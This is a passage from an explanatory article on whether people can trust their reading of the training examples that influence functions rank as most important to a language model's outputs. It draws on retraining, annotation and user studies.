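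The two models' scores also had little in common, with an average correlation of 0.02 across the 36 questions that both models answered. But 18 of the 20 slope documents appeared in the smaller model's top 100 lists and 8 in the larger model's, so at least six appeared in both. Two rankings can therefore be almost unrelated over millions of documents and share a few that people notice.

### Procedure or layout?

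Ruis and colleagues also looked for procedures without reading the documents. If a document helps because it shows how to calculate a slope, it should help with any slope question, whatever the numbers. They therefore measured how well the scores of all 5 million documents correlated between pairs of questions. In the smaller model, the average correlation between two slope questions was 0.32.

Such questions also look alike, so they added control questions that resembled the originals but needed no reasoning. One stated that the slope of a line was −22 and then asked for the slope. Its scores had an average correlation of only 0.05 with those of the slope questions. Ruis and colleagues also counted how many pairs within each group had a higher correlation than any they found between that group and questions outside it:

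| Questions | Model | Pairs above the highest outside correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35 billion | 138 of 190 |
| Slopes | 7 billion | 120 of 190 |
| Two-step sums | 7 billion | 84 of 190 |
| Linear equations | 35 billion | 34 of 190 |
| Facts | 7 billion | 5 of 780 |
| Facts | 35 billion | 0 of 780 |

The evidence for a shared procedure is good for slopes, mixed for sums and weak for linear equations. Ruis and colleagues conclude that superficial similarity mostly explains the correlations for linear equations. The labels from Command R+ fit this conclusion, because they look more like signs of a shared topic than of a shared method. For the linear equation questions, it labelled documents as containing unsolved linear equations about 13,400 times and as containing mathematics that solves a linear equation for a variable about 2,400 times.

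Layout matters even in slope calculations. Two answers from the larger model that were identical except for their numbers had a correlation of 0.89. Two answers from the smaller model followed the same steps to the same result, −22, but one had fewer line breaks, and their correlation was 0.55. Ruis and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the layout, and found the highest correlations when both procedure and layout matched. Their models tended to write out the same procedure similarly, so the study can't fully separate the effects of procedure and layout.

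Kim and colleagues found in 2026 that gradients cluster by answer format much more than by subject, which makes this worry more serious than it seemed in 2024. To settle it, someone would need to ask the model for the same calculation in several layouts and check whether the same documents stayed at the top.

Ruis and colleagues scored a sample of only 2.5 billion tokens of the training data, so they may have missed the documents that matter most for reasoning if those are rare. They think this is unlikely because the top documents were relevant and the models were doing very simple maths.

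Training on procedures can help a model. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that training briefly on abstract, structured data early on improved later training on language, code and mathematics. But that data is very different from the worksheets and slope formulas in Ruis and colleagues' lists, so the result doesn't show why those documents scored highly.

### Texts that state a fact and texts that teach it

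For factual questions, the natural group to look for is the texts that state the fact. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first quantitative test of whether attribution methods find these texts. As Park and colleagues describe it, researchers fine-tune a language model on a collection of abstracts, ask it for a fact, and check whether the method ranks the abstracts that express that fact near the top.

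Methods based on gradients and on internal representations both did worse than BM25, which matches examples only by shared words and doesn't use the model. Akyürek and colleagues took this as a sign that attribution methods had a lot of room to improve.

Another explanation is that the texts that state a fact may not be the ones that most affect the model's answer. In 2024, Chang and colleagues tested how well different methods found each kind of text. For texts that state a fact, they ranked 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for each of 5,415 facts, with an average of 2.5 correct sentences per fact. For influential texts, they used the extra training step described earlier. BM25 was better at finding texts that stated the fact, while their own method, TrackStar, was better at finding texts that made the model more likely to give the answer.

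They also found that earlier tests were far too easy, because methods had to pick out the correct texts from only about 300 others. Their version of TRAK had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 in the small test, roughly the score it would get if the first correct sentence usually ranked second or third. With all 19.6 million sentences, the score fell to 0.001.

Many of the influential texts that did not state the fact supported it indirectly, by strengthening the model's associations with a type of relation, a common entity or a name. For example, a page that lists American colleges but not Carleton could still help a model complete "Carleton College is located in the following country" with "USA". A reader looking for the source of the fact would probably dismiss that page as noise. As models grew and trained on more text, the influential texts more often stated the fact, so readers may recognise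 more of them in larger models.

These results weaken the common argument that a list can be trusted because its texts are obviously relevant, because BM25 can produce such a list without any information about what the model learned. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that searches several trillion tokens of a model's training data in real time for word-for-word matches with its output. A match shows that the words were in the training data, but not that the matching text contributed to the output.

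Readers are sometimes looking for superficial similarities among the top examples. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) used influence functions to look for artifacts, which are accidental patterns in the data that a model can exploit instead of learning the task. If a model relies on such a pattern, top examples that share similar wording may correctly explain its behaviour.

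### What reading can and cannot support

Each kind of group that people have reported calls for a different check:

| What the texts share | Reported case | A check that goes beyond reading |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Clips for sale and clips on an elevator | Compare the list with one from BM25 |
| Topic or theme | A joke biography and political satire | Translate the query and score the same texts again |
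| Task or procedure | Slope questions and documents with the slope formula | Ask for the same calculation in another layout |
| Format | Questions about gold and houseflies, both with short answers in quotation marks | Keep the layout and change the question |

In the last case, Ruis and colleagues compared the document scores for two factual questions, one asking for the chemical symbol for gold and the other for the common name for a housefly's larva. The scores had a correlation of 0.63, the highest the researchers found between any two factual questions.

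Reading the top examples can support the claims that they are alike and that a person can name what they have in common. Grosse and colleagues hired crowdworkers to read top passages for seven queries, and the workers found most of the passages relevant, although people can also see connections that aren't there. Reading the top of a list can't show whether the examples are few, because that depends on how the scores are distributed.

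People also can't tell from reading the top examples whether the scores that ranked them are right. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tested. They blamed approximation errors, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and the fact that changes in a model's parameters don't always produce matching changes in its behaviour.

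In a retraining test, Ruis and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, then removed 2,000 of them and trained again. Accuracy was 57% after random removal and 38% after removing the examples that influence functions ranked highest. Influence scores can therefore identify examples that affect accuracy, at least in fine-tuning, but the test doesn't show what those examples had in common.

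A reader who wants to know why examples score highly should at least look at the bottom of the ranking too, where the documents make the answer less likely. In the smaller model's top 50 documents for reasoning questions, the programming site StackExchange appeared about 50 times as often as in the training data. Ruis and colleagues found an almost identical mix of sources at the bottom, and StackExchange was also over-represented for the control questions, which needed no reasoning. The top lists therefore don't show that programming discussions help the model to reason. A document from StackExchange was more likely to affect the answer, but its source gave little indication of whether it would make the answer more or less likely.

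## How far can a person's reading of the list be trusted?

A person's account of what ten influential examples have in common is weaker evidence than it seems. People can usually name a common theme, but they also find themes in random lists, and a list with one real theme often has several.

Suppose a reader counts something as a theme if at least three of the ten texts share it. If one text in ten mentions food, a random list has food as a theme about 7% of the time. But if she might notice any of fifty properties, each as common as food and occurring independently, a random list has at least one theme about 97% of the time.

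The engineer with the forum posts also knows the query, a suggestion to rub salt into a burn, so she is looking for jokes or bad advice before she opens the first post. She reads only the top ten, so she doesn't find out what she would have seen in ten posts from elsewhere in the data.

### Themes in random lists

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) measured how often people find themes that aren't there. It studied the similar habit of interpreting a neuron (one number in a model's internal state) by reading the sentences that activate it most. The model was BERT, an early language model from Google. Two annotators read each list of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had picked them.

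| Source of the ten sentences | Lists | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 25 | 20 | 2 | 3 |
| Highest along a random direction | 33 | 27 | 6 | 0 |
| Random | 29 | 4 | 11 | 14 |

Real readers are therefore stricter than the one in the calculation above. Even so, an annotator working alone would have reported a pattern in about a third of the random lists, compared with 84% of the neuron lists. The number of patterns found also varied by annotator, from about 0.5 per list to 1.6.

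The random directions are a bigger problem for reading ranked lists. Each one mixes all the neurons in arbitrary proportions, so there is no reason to expect it to stand for a concept. Yet the top sentences for random directions had patterns as often as the top sentences for single neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to BERT placing similar sentences near one another. The sentences furthest out in any direction therefore tend to be close together and to have something in common, whether or not the direction stands for a concept.

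The patterns also depended on which collection the sentences came from. For one neuron, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia passages began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels described people handling objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Across four collections, the annotated neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each. Someone who had searched only one collection would have confidently given the neuron a clear name without seeing any sign that it was incomplete.

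Influence lists could mislead people in the same way, since gradient methods also rank examples by how far they lie along a direction. One difference is that an influence list is supposed to come from the model's own training data, so a different theme in another corpus wouldn't make the theme found in the list wrong. But researchers usually score only part of the training data, as Grosse et al. and Ruis et al. did, and another part might have produced a different theme.

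### Which property, and compared with what?

Even when the examples do share a theme, the reader has to guess which shared property mattered. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) argue in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* that this follows from how people understand behaviour in general. They draw on psychological research into the everyday ("folk") concepts people use to explain what others do.

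In one of their examples, a self-driving car speeds and crashes because debris on its camera made the software misread a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h. A satisfying explanation includes a cause in the world (the debris), how the software represented the situation (a limit of 50), and a contrast case (the same drive with a clean camera). If one of these is missing, people tend to fill it in themselves and may get it wrong.

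An influential training example is a cause of the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show what the model represented in it, and the reader has to guess the contrast. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a model that sorts pictures of animals into carnivores and non-carnivores. The model correctly labels a cat as a carnivore, and the attribution method returns a training picture of a tiger. A reader will probably look for what the cat and the tiger share, and might settle on the cat family or on striped fur.

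Then the model labels a lion as a non-carnivore, and the method returns the same tiger. The reader, who looked for a similarity the first time, may now take the tiger as a contrast and ask why the model treated the lion differently. Stripes are one possible answer, but so is any other difference between the two pictures, including the background.

The sign of the score helps a little. Suppose the tiger's training label was "carnivore". If the model represents the lion and the tiger similarly, training on the tiger should make the model more likely to label the lion "carnivore" too, which reduces the error. If training on the tiger increased the error, the model probably represents the two animals as opposites in some respect. Neither sign shows whether stripes, background or something else was responsible.

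For Jacovi and colleagues, an explanation succeeds if the reader's idea of the model remains consistent with further observations of its behaviour. The cat-family theory has already failed, because a lion is a cat. The stripes theory predicts that the model will call a zebra a carnivore, which is easy to check. Their argument is conceptual and uses an imaginary reader, so it shows how a reader could go wrong but not how often real readers do.

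### What happens when people use the lists

The most direct evidence comes from *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), which planted faults in image models and checked whether explanations, including influence rankings of the training images, would reveal them. The models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knee X-rays, or identified dog breeds. To create a fault, the researchers added a signal, such as a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, to the training images of one class. They counted a model as defective if adding the signal to images it had put in other classes made it move more than 85% of them into the class trained with the signal.

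When the test image contained the signal, a defective model's top training images contained it more often than a normal model's. So an engineer who already suspects the hospital tag can confirm it by testing a tagged X-ray. For test images without the signal, a statistical comparison of the rankings did not distinguish defective models from normal ones.

That comparison used a common measure of quality, the share of top training images in the same class as the test image. This share went up in the defective models, probably because the tag appeared in only one class, so images that the model grouped by tag also had the same label. Adebayo and colleagues warn that the measure can give false confidence in a faulty model, because the model's lists look tidier.

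They then asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. Some participants knew that the model might rely on a spurious signal and others did not. These were the median answers for three of the conditions:

| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
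|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for chosen concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

With influential images, the median was 3 in every condition. Without a warning, the images made people warier of the defective model than the predictions alone did, but people were just as wary of the normal model as of the defective one. Only participants who had both a warning and the concept scores, which measure how much a class depends on a property the user specifies, clearly rejected the defective model.

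This is fairly strong evidence that influential images didn't help people find an unexpected fault. It is less direct evidence about whether people can name what the images share, because participants only had to rate a model and give reasons. Adebayo and colleagues also calculated influence on a simpler linear model trained to imitate the original, so a better method might have produced better lists.

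Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the lists contain the information even if people can't see it. They replaced the human reader with a classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 defective and 100 normal models on simple pictures of shapes, and listed the most influential training pictures for many test pictures. They trained the classifier on lists from 70 models of each kind to tell whether a list came from a defective model, then tested it on lists from the other 60 models. Its accuracy was between 67.5% and 88.7%, depending on the signal and the set of pictures, compared with 50% for guessing.

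The classifier did better than chance even when the test picture lacked the signal and belonged to an unaffected class. But it had a large advantage over an engineer, who has one model and doesn't know what is wrong with it. The classifier was trained on thousands of labelled lists from models with the same fault it had to detect.

### How little user research there is

Few researchers have tested how well people understand influential examples, and most of the tests are small or measure something else. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) reports a study in which nine graduate students looked for misleading patterns that the researchers had inserted into film reviews. When given influential examples, the students spent the least time and queried the model least, mostly because they gave up early. The students had experience with similar models, and the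 study used only film reviews.

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) includes one of the few comparisons with a random list. People checked 100 examples of human feedback selected by influence functions and 100 random ones, and found more mislabelled examples in the first group. This supports using influence to find labelling errors. But the researchers had decided beforehand what people should look for, and checking for a known problem is much easier than finding a theme.

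Other studies measure people's trust in a model, which can grow even when they are wrong about how it works. In a 2019 study described by Barshan and colleagues, Zhou and others showed people highly influential examples alongside a prediction and examined how this affected their trust in the model.

The evidence is a little more encouraging for training examples chosen by similarity. In *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021), 14 physicians used a model that classified heartbeats. When they saw which features of a heartbeat had mattered, they often talked themselves into accepting wrong predictions. They were better at judging whether a prediction was reliable when they saw the training heartbeats that the model represented most similarly. But the physicians were experts in the data, and they saw nearest neighbours rather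 than influential examples. Poché and colleagues, who consider influential examples harder to interpret than similar ones, called in 2023 for more user studies.

*Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021), a survey of work on debugging language models, describes experiments that replaced human feedback on suspicious training examples with the true labels. Such experiments can test a debugging system, but they assume that people would give correct feedback. That assumption matters even more if explanation is the distinctive use of attribution, as *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues.

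### Choosing a better list

One response is to change which examples people see. The top ten may be near copies of one another, so the reader sees one reason ten times and misses the others. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) measures how well a small selection covers the query. It approximates the query's gradient as a weighted average of the selected examples' gradients, then divides the squared length of the query's gradient by the squared error of the approximation. The result is given in decibels, where 0 is no better than selecting nothing.

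Suppose the gradient for the burn advice is (2, 2, 1), where the numbers relate to salt, burns and something else, in that order. A recipe for salted fish has the gradient (4, 0, 0), and a first-aid leaflet has (0, 4, 0). Two copies of the recipe can only give (4, 0, 0). The squared error is then 9, the same as the squared length of the burn-advice gradient, so the score is 0. Weighting the recipe and the leaflet equally gives (2, 2, 0), which reduces the squared error to 1 and raises the score to 9.5 decibels.

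Schoenegger and Roth tested selections of 1 to 25 examples for three small language models. Common selection strategies often scored worse than picking examples at random, which they attribute to outliers and redundancy. Their alternative picks a few of the 100 most influential examples so that each of the 100 has a similar example in the selection. It also gives some weight to influence.

The poor results for common strategies may partly reflect how the score works. Because the weights must add up to one, a single example whose gradient points in exactly the same direction as the query's but is three times as long scores −6 decibels. A good score also doesn't mean that a person will understand the selection better. Schoenegger and Roth left user studies out of their scope, and a more varied list could well be harder to name, though it would at least make it harder for the engineer to mistake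 one cluster of posts for the whole explanation.

### Letting a model describe the group

Another response is to describe the group automatically, using far more examples than a person could read. In *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026) did this for reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own attempts at a problem. They scored each attempt by whether its gradient pointed the same way as the gradient for a set of good solutions, and discarded those with negative scores.

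To find out what the scores reflected, they read a tenth of the attempts with correct answers and identified three kinds of flawed reasoning, such as skipping essential steps. They then had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, label the rest. Its labels matched human labels in 93 of the 100 cases they checked. Flawed reasoning was more common among the attempts with negative scores.

They also trained a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large set of features from unlabelled data, on numerical representations of the attempts. (Kowal and colleagues use such features to group training examples.) An automated system named the five features most active in each group. The names described step-by-step arithmetic and clear algebra for positive scores, and arithmetic shortcuts, inconsistent logic and repeated errors with units for negative scores.

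This method compares examples that help with examples that hurt, which supplies the contrast Jacovi and colleagues found missing, and it doesn't rely on the ten most extreme cases. But the names could still describe something that occurs alongside high scores without affecting them. If wrong answers were more common in the negative group, features of wrong answers would show up there whether or not they affected the scores. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) takes a related approach to learning readable descriptions of preference data. Any such description also raises the question of whether it predicts anything about examples not used to produce it.

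### A fair test of a name

The engineer could test her own name for the forum posts in four steps:

1. Take the 200 highest-scoring posts and put half of them aside unread.
2. Make comparison lists. Some should contain random posts that match the top ones in length, source and number of words shared with the query. Others should contain the top posts for unrelated queries, because the BERT study found that almost any ranking produces a pattern.
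3. Give the lists to readers who know neither the query nor which list is which, and ask them to name a theme or say that there is none.
4. Give the name to someone else, who uses it to pick out the unread top posts from pairs in which the other post is a matched random one.

In the last step, guessing would get about 50 of 100 pairs right, and would get 60 or more right only about 3% of the time. If readers find equally convincing themes in the comparison lists, or if the name doesn't help pick out the unread posts, she should drop the name.

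A name can pass all four steps and still be the wrong one. If the top posts are sarcastic and full of bad advice, "sarcastic" will pick out the unread posts quite well even if only the advice matters. To separate the two, she needs new sarcastic and sincere posts, some of each with bad advice and some without. They should be similar in length and wording, and she should score them all for the original query. If sincere bad advice scores as high as sarcastic bad advice, and sarcasm without bad advice scores close to zero, then the sarcasm was incidental.

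Nobody seems to have run the whole test on an influence list, though researchers have used parts of it elsewhere. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a study of 1,150 people that tested whether heatmaps of what an image classifier was responding to helped people predict its decisions on new pictures. One group saw heatmaps unrelated to the classifier and predicted its decisions worse than people who had no explanation. If names work the same way, an engineer given a wrong name would predict the model's behaviour worse than one given no name.

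## Do the top examples contain the property the model learned?

People who name what the top examples have in common can rarely check their answer, because nobody knows which training examples taught the model the behaviour. Two studies from late 2026 avoided this problem by using models small enough to retrain. Both deal mainly with grammar, because a program can find most of the sentences that contain a given construction. The researchers could therefore count the top examples that contained it, and measure what a model lost when retrained without chosen sentences.

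### Removing a property, then looking for it

In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence scores find the sentences that taught a model a known property. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", the test had four steps:

1. Split the training text into sentences with a reflexive pronoun and sentences without one.
2. Train one model on all the sentences, and another only on those without reflexives.
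3. Show both models pairs of sentences such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Keep the pairs where the full model gives the correct sentence a higher probability and the filtered model doesn't.
4. Score 5 million training sentences for each remaining pair, and count how many of the top ten contain a reflexive.

The third step matters because a model might learn to prefer "himself" without ever seeing a reflexive. In that case, the top ten examples could be correct even if none of them contained a reflexive.

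The researchers repeated the test for three other constructions:

| Property | Correct sentence | Incorrect sentence |
|---|---|---|
| "There are" quantifiers | There are few cars. | There are all cars. |
| Negative polarity items (words like "anymore" that usually need a negation) | I'm not playing anymore. | I'm playing anymore. |
| Wh-islands (question phrases that can't be split up) | Which girls ran? | Which ran girls? |

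They ranked training sentences by influence contrast, a sentence's score for the correct member of the pair minus its score for the incorrect one. A training sentence about injured boys makes both "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" more likely, so its two scores largely cancel out.

The results below are for a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, that was trained on 5.6 billion tokens. They show what share of the top ten sentences contained the property, on average. K-FAC is EK-FAC without the step that re-measures the curvature.

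| Property | Pairs kept | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are" quantifiers | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Negative polarity items | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Wh-islands | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Reflexives | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

Even with the best method, only about three of the top ten sentences for a reflexive query would contain a reflexive. The scores still reflect something the model learned, since the top ten usually contained the property more often for pairs that depended on it than for other pairs. But this difference was small for reflexives and wh-islands.

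The contrast also requires a matching incorrect sentence, which people rarely have. When the researchers ranked by the correct sentence alone, the results were similar for "there are" quantifiers and wh-islands, but much worse for reflexives and negative polarity items. The engineer with the burn advice could pair the answer about salt with one about cold water, but those answers differ in many ways.

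The top ten sentences ranked by BM25, the word-matching formula, all contained reflexives. This test was easy for BM25 because the two test sentences differ only in "himself" and "herself", so under the contrast it just matches the right word. The researchers had also identified reflexives by searching for the same words. BM25 matched the best influence method on wh-islands too, but did worse on the other two constructions.

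The percentages are only approximate, partly because the filters mislabelled some sentences. In a hand check of 100 sentences, only 62% of those the wh-island filter marked had the construction, and the filter found only 62% of the sentences that did.

Each model was also a single training run, and the full and filtered models saw their sentences in different orders. The filtered model got 103 reflexive pairs right that the full model got wrong, while the full model got 354 right that the filtered model got wrong. If many of the 103 differences were due to chance, some of the 354 probably were too, and there is no reason to expect the top examples for those pairs to contain reflexives. For "there are" quantifiers and negative polarity items, only one pair each was right in the filtered model and wrong in the full model.

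### What the other sentences contained

When a top sentence did contain the property, it usually contained the same word as the query. Of the top sentences with a reflexive, 96% had the query's reflexive and 3.5% had a different one. For negative polarity items, the figures were 79% and 17%. These groups are therefore narrower than the grammatical categories. A query about "himself" mostly retrieves sentences with "himself", partly because a sentence with "herself" supports the incorrect member of the pair.

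Most of the sentences without the property contained a partial cue, something related to the construction. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it links "boy" with a masculine pronoun. For negative polarity items, some sentences had only the negation or only the polarity item. As the amount of training text grew, the top tens for reflexives included fewer sentences with a reflexive and more with related constructions.

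Some of the top sentences may seem partly relevant only because almost any sentence is partly relevant to something. Sindlinger and colleagues identified the partial cues by studying the top sentences, and they don't report how often random sentences contain the same cues. If half of all sentences contain one, a list in which 30% of the sentences contain reflexives and the rest are random would look 65% relevant.

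### One entity is often enough

The same study also tested facts, such as Paris being the capital of France. A model counted as having learned a fact if it ranked the right answer first in three different wordings. To remove a fact from the training data, the researchers deleted every sentence that named both of its entities. They also deleted sentences that named only one, unless that entity appeared in 30,000 sentences or more.

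A model trained on Wikipedia learned 659 of the 3,221 facts that had at least ten supporting sentences. Of these, 398 (about 60%) remained in the filtered model despite the extensive deletion, and the other 261 served as the queries.

Only 26% of the sentences that the best method ranked in its top ten named both entities. For a model trained on the general corpus, the figure was 35%. With K-FAC and the Wikipedia model, 19% of the top sentences named both entities and 66% named only one. Between 4% and 9% stated the same relation with a different answer, such as a sentence about the capital of Germany.

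Chang and colleagues had already found that texts can support a fact without stating it. Still, some of these single-entity sentences may rank highly only because unit normalisation favours short texts.

A retraining experiment suggests that texts about one entity do matter. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) used OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data and saved snapshots. They replaced some documents in the stretch of training data that followed an early snapshot, then retrained the model from that snapshot on the altered data. They tested the retrained model on facts that the original had learned during that stretch.

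Replacing the documents that named both entities made the model learn fewer of these facts, but its accuracy was still 31 to 67 points higher than always guessing the most common answer would give. Replacing every document that named either entity stopped the model from learning any of them, while its accuracy on other facts barely changed.

This is good evidence that single-entity documents contribute as a group, though the second replacement affected far more of the documents (17% to 44%) than the first (less than 5%). The second replacement also included the documents that named both entities, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model could learn a fact from single-entity documents alone.

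### Direct and indirect evidence

In research on grammar, a sentence that contains a construction is called direct evidence for it. Any other sentence that helps a learner get the construction right is indirect evidence.

Language models can learn a lot from indirect evidence. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes models trained on text from which researchers had filtered out one construction at a time. The filtering had little effect on the models' judgements of which sentences were grammatical.

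Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, tested where language models get a preference about word order. English speakers can say "gave the dog a bone" or "gave a bone to the dog", and they tend to put the shorter phrase first. Small models trained on about 88 million words learned the same preference. They kept it when the researchers removed every sentence containing this choice, but gradually lost it as the researchers reordered the remaining sentences to put long phrases first. Direct evidence mattered too, because reversing the order in the sentences that did contain the choice was enough to cancel the preference.

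Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024) report the strongest contrary result in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* They added sentences with invented words to 16 million words of Wikipedia training text, repeating each added sentence up to 100 times. A model might then have to prefer "wug has devoted herself" to "wug has devoted himself". Models generally learned such preferences when the added sentence was the test sentence itself. They learned from sentences with the same structure but different words, such as "wug is painting herself", in about half of the seven grammatical phenomena tested. In most phenomena, they failed to learn from sentences with a different structure, such as "wug judges her work".

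That last sentence is much like "the boy hurt his knee", which Sindlinger's team counted as a partial cue, so there is reason to doubt that such cues teach a model anything. But Oba's models had to learn a property of a new word from at most 100 exposures. A model that already knows the word "boy" and sees thousands of related sentences may do better.

### Removing the indirect evidence

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, from October 2026, used influence functions to find which training sentences contribute most to a model's grammatical behaviour. It covered 15 grammatical phenomena and five models, each with 67 million parameters and trained on the same 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences.

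Its behaviour measure uses the margin, m, which is the log-probability of the correct sentence minus that of the incorrect one. The loss on a pair is −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). A small change in a pair's margin changes its loss in proportion to σ(−m). This factor is about 0.05 for a pair that the model gets right with a margin of 3, and about 0.73 for one it gets wrong with a margin of −1. Training sentences therefore score highly if they would help with pairs that the model gets wrong or barely gets right.

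The researchers averaged this loss over several hundred pairs to get one ranking for each phenomenon and model. They set aside the sentences that a filter had marked as direct evidence and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then retrained the model without those 60,000 sentences and tested it on new pairs.

For comparison, they also retrained models without 60,000 random sentences of the same length and with similarly common words, and without the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest. Neither group contained direct evidence. These are the average accuracies for six of the phenomena:

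| Phenomenon | Nothing removed | Random removed | BM25 removed | Influential removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural subjects and verbs ("The woman cleans") | 92.6% | 93.1% | 93.0% | 89.9% |
| Determiners and nouns ("those horses") | 94.1% | 94.2% | 94.2% | 85.6% |
| Superlative quantifiers ("more than 5 forks") | 74.6% | 72.5% | 74.3% | 40.1% |
| "Ever" after "only" ("Only Bill would ever complain") | 81.9% | 83.9% | 82.4% | 42.0% |
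| "Ever" in questions ("Should I ever join?") | 31.0% | 33.0% | 22.8% | 3.7% |
| Reflexives moved forward ("It's herself who Karen criticized") | 55.4% | 50.7% | 58.7% | 6.3% |

Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for all 15 phenomena in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 points, with a median of about 12. Removing a phenomenon's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another phenomenon's evidence lowered it by only 0.3 points.

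This is strong evidence that influence scores can pick out a group of sentences that is important to a model's behaviour, even when none of them passes the filter for the construction. It is less clear that the model always lost what it had learned about grammar. A model that had learned nothing about a construction would probably score about 50%, but some of these models scored well below that, so they had come to pick the incorrect sentence more often than the correct one.

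The biggest losses were mostly in phenomena that the models had never learned well. The new test pairs came from the same templates as the pairs used for the ranking, so the removals may have shifted the models' preferences about the templates, a possibility acknowledged in the study.

Shared words explain little here, because removing the BM25 sentences made almost no difference to most phenomena. They seem to matter more for factual questions. When Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the documents that BM25 ranked highest for multiple-choice questions, accuracy on newly learned answers fell by 13 to 42 points.

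Removing 60,000 random sentences of direct evidence also lowered accuracy less than removing the indirect evidence did. For superlative quantifiers, accuracy fell only to 71.3%. But this comparison favours the indirect evidence, because the indirect sentences were the most influential ones and the direct sentences were chosen at random. It also covers only the five phenomena with enough direct evidence.

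### How far down the list to read

Direct evidence made up 34.1% of the 60,000 most influential sentences for one phenomenon and less than 19% for each of the other 14. These shares are low partly because the constructions are rare. Only about 28,600 sentences in the corpus had a "there are" quantifier, too few to fill half of a list of 60,000.

Shorter lists give a different impression:

| Phenomenon | Direct evidence in the top 100 | In the top 1,000 | In the top 60,000 | In the whole corpus |
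|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are" quantifiers | 90.0% | 60.9% | 14.9% | 1.17% |
| "Ever" after a negation | 67.8% | 41.5% | 5.7% | 0.52% |
| Determiners and nouns | 24.8% | 17.9% | 3.8% | 0.47% |
| Reflexives after a relative clause | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

A reader of the top 100 sentences for "there are" quantifiers would easily name the construction, and nearly all of the sentences would contain it. But the reader would have no reason to suspect that most of the next 59,900 sentences lacked it, or that removing the influential sentences without it would make the model worse. For reflexives after a relative clause, only one or two of the top 100 sentences would contain the construction, and a reader might well decide that the list was noise.

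### What the influential sentences share

The influential sentences that lacked the construction still resembled it in structure. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* measured this by splitting each filter into separate conditions and counting how many of the structural conditions a sentence met.

For example, one test pair includes a sentence about patients "who can sell some couch" and who didn't investigate "themselves". The filter for this pair requires a reflexive whose verb has a subject, and a relative clause inside that subject. One of the influential sentences, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", has the reflexive and the subject but no relative clause, so it meets only the first condition.

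By this measure, the influential sentences had a median of 4.7 times as much of the structure as the matched random sentences. This median covers 11 of the phenomena, because the measure could not distinguish the groups for the other four. The influential sentences scored only 1.15 to 1.33 times as high as the random ones on shared words.

Related phenomena also shared more of their indirect evidence. Two phenomena from the same linguistic category shared an average of 11.7% of their 60,000 sentences, compared with 5.8% for phenomena from different categories. Two random sets of this size would share about 2.5%.

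The researchers then grouped the phenomena by repeatedly joining those with the highest average overlap. This recovered three of the five linguistic categories that had more than one member: agreement between determiners and nouns, agreement between subjects and verbs, and the rules for pronouns and reflexives. It did not recover the other two, quantifiers and negative polarity items, but joined "ever" after a negation with "there are" quantifiers, perhaps because both involve negation.

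Groups found with influence functions can be real, and can affect what a model does, while being much broader than the concept a person would name. The ESPN sentence belongs with the one about the patients because both have a reflexive that must agree with its subject. Most people would not notice this in a list of Wikipedia sentences about television, couches and other topics. The researchers could draw on a century of linguistics to decide which structures to look for, but they could still describe the groups only as having more of certain structures than usual.

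The engineer has no such theory of bad medical advice. If the model learned the salt answer the way models learn these constructions, sarcastic posts about burns might be only the direct evidence for it. Filtering them out could still leave thousands of influential posts that have nothing obviously wrong with them.

### Could any sentence count as relevant?

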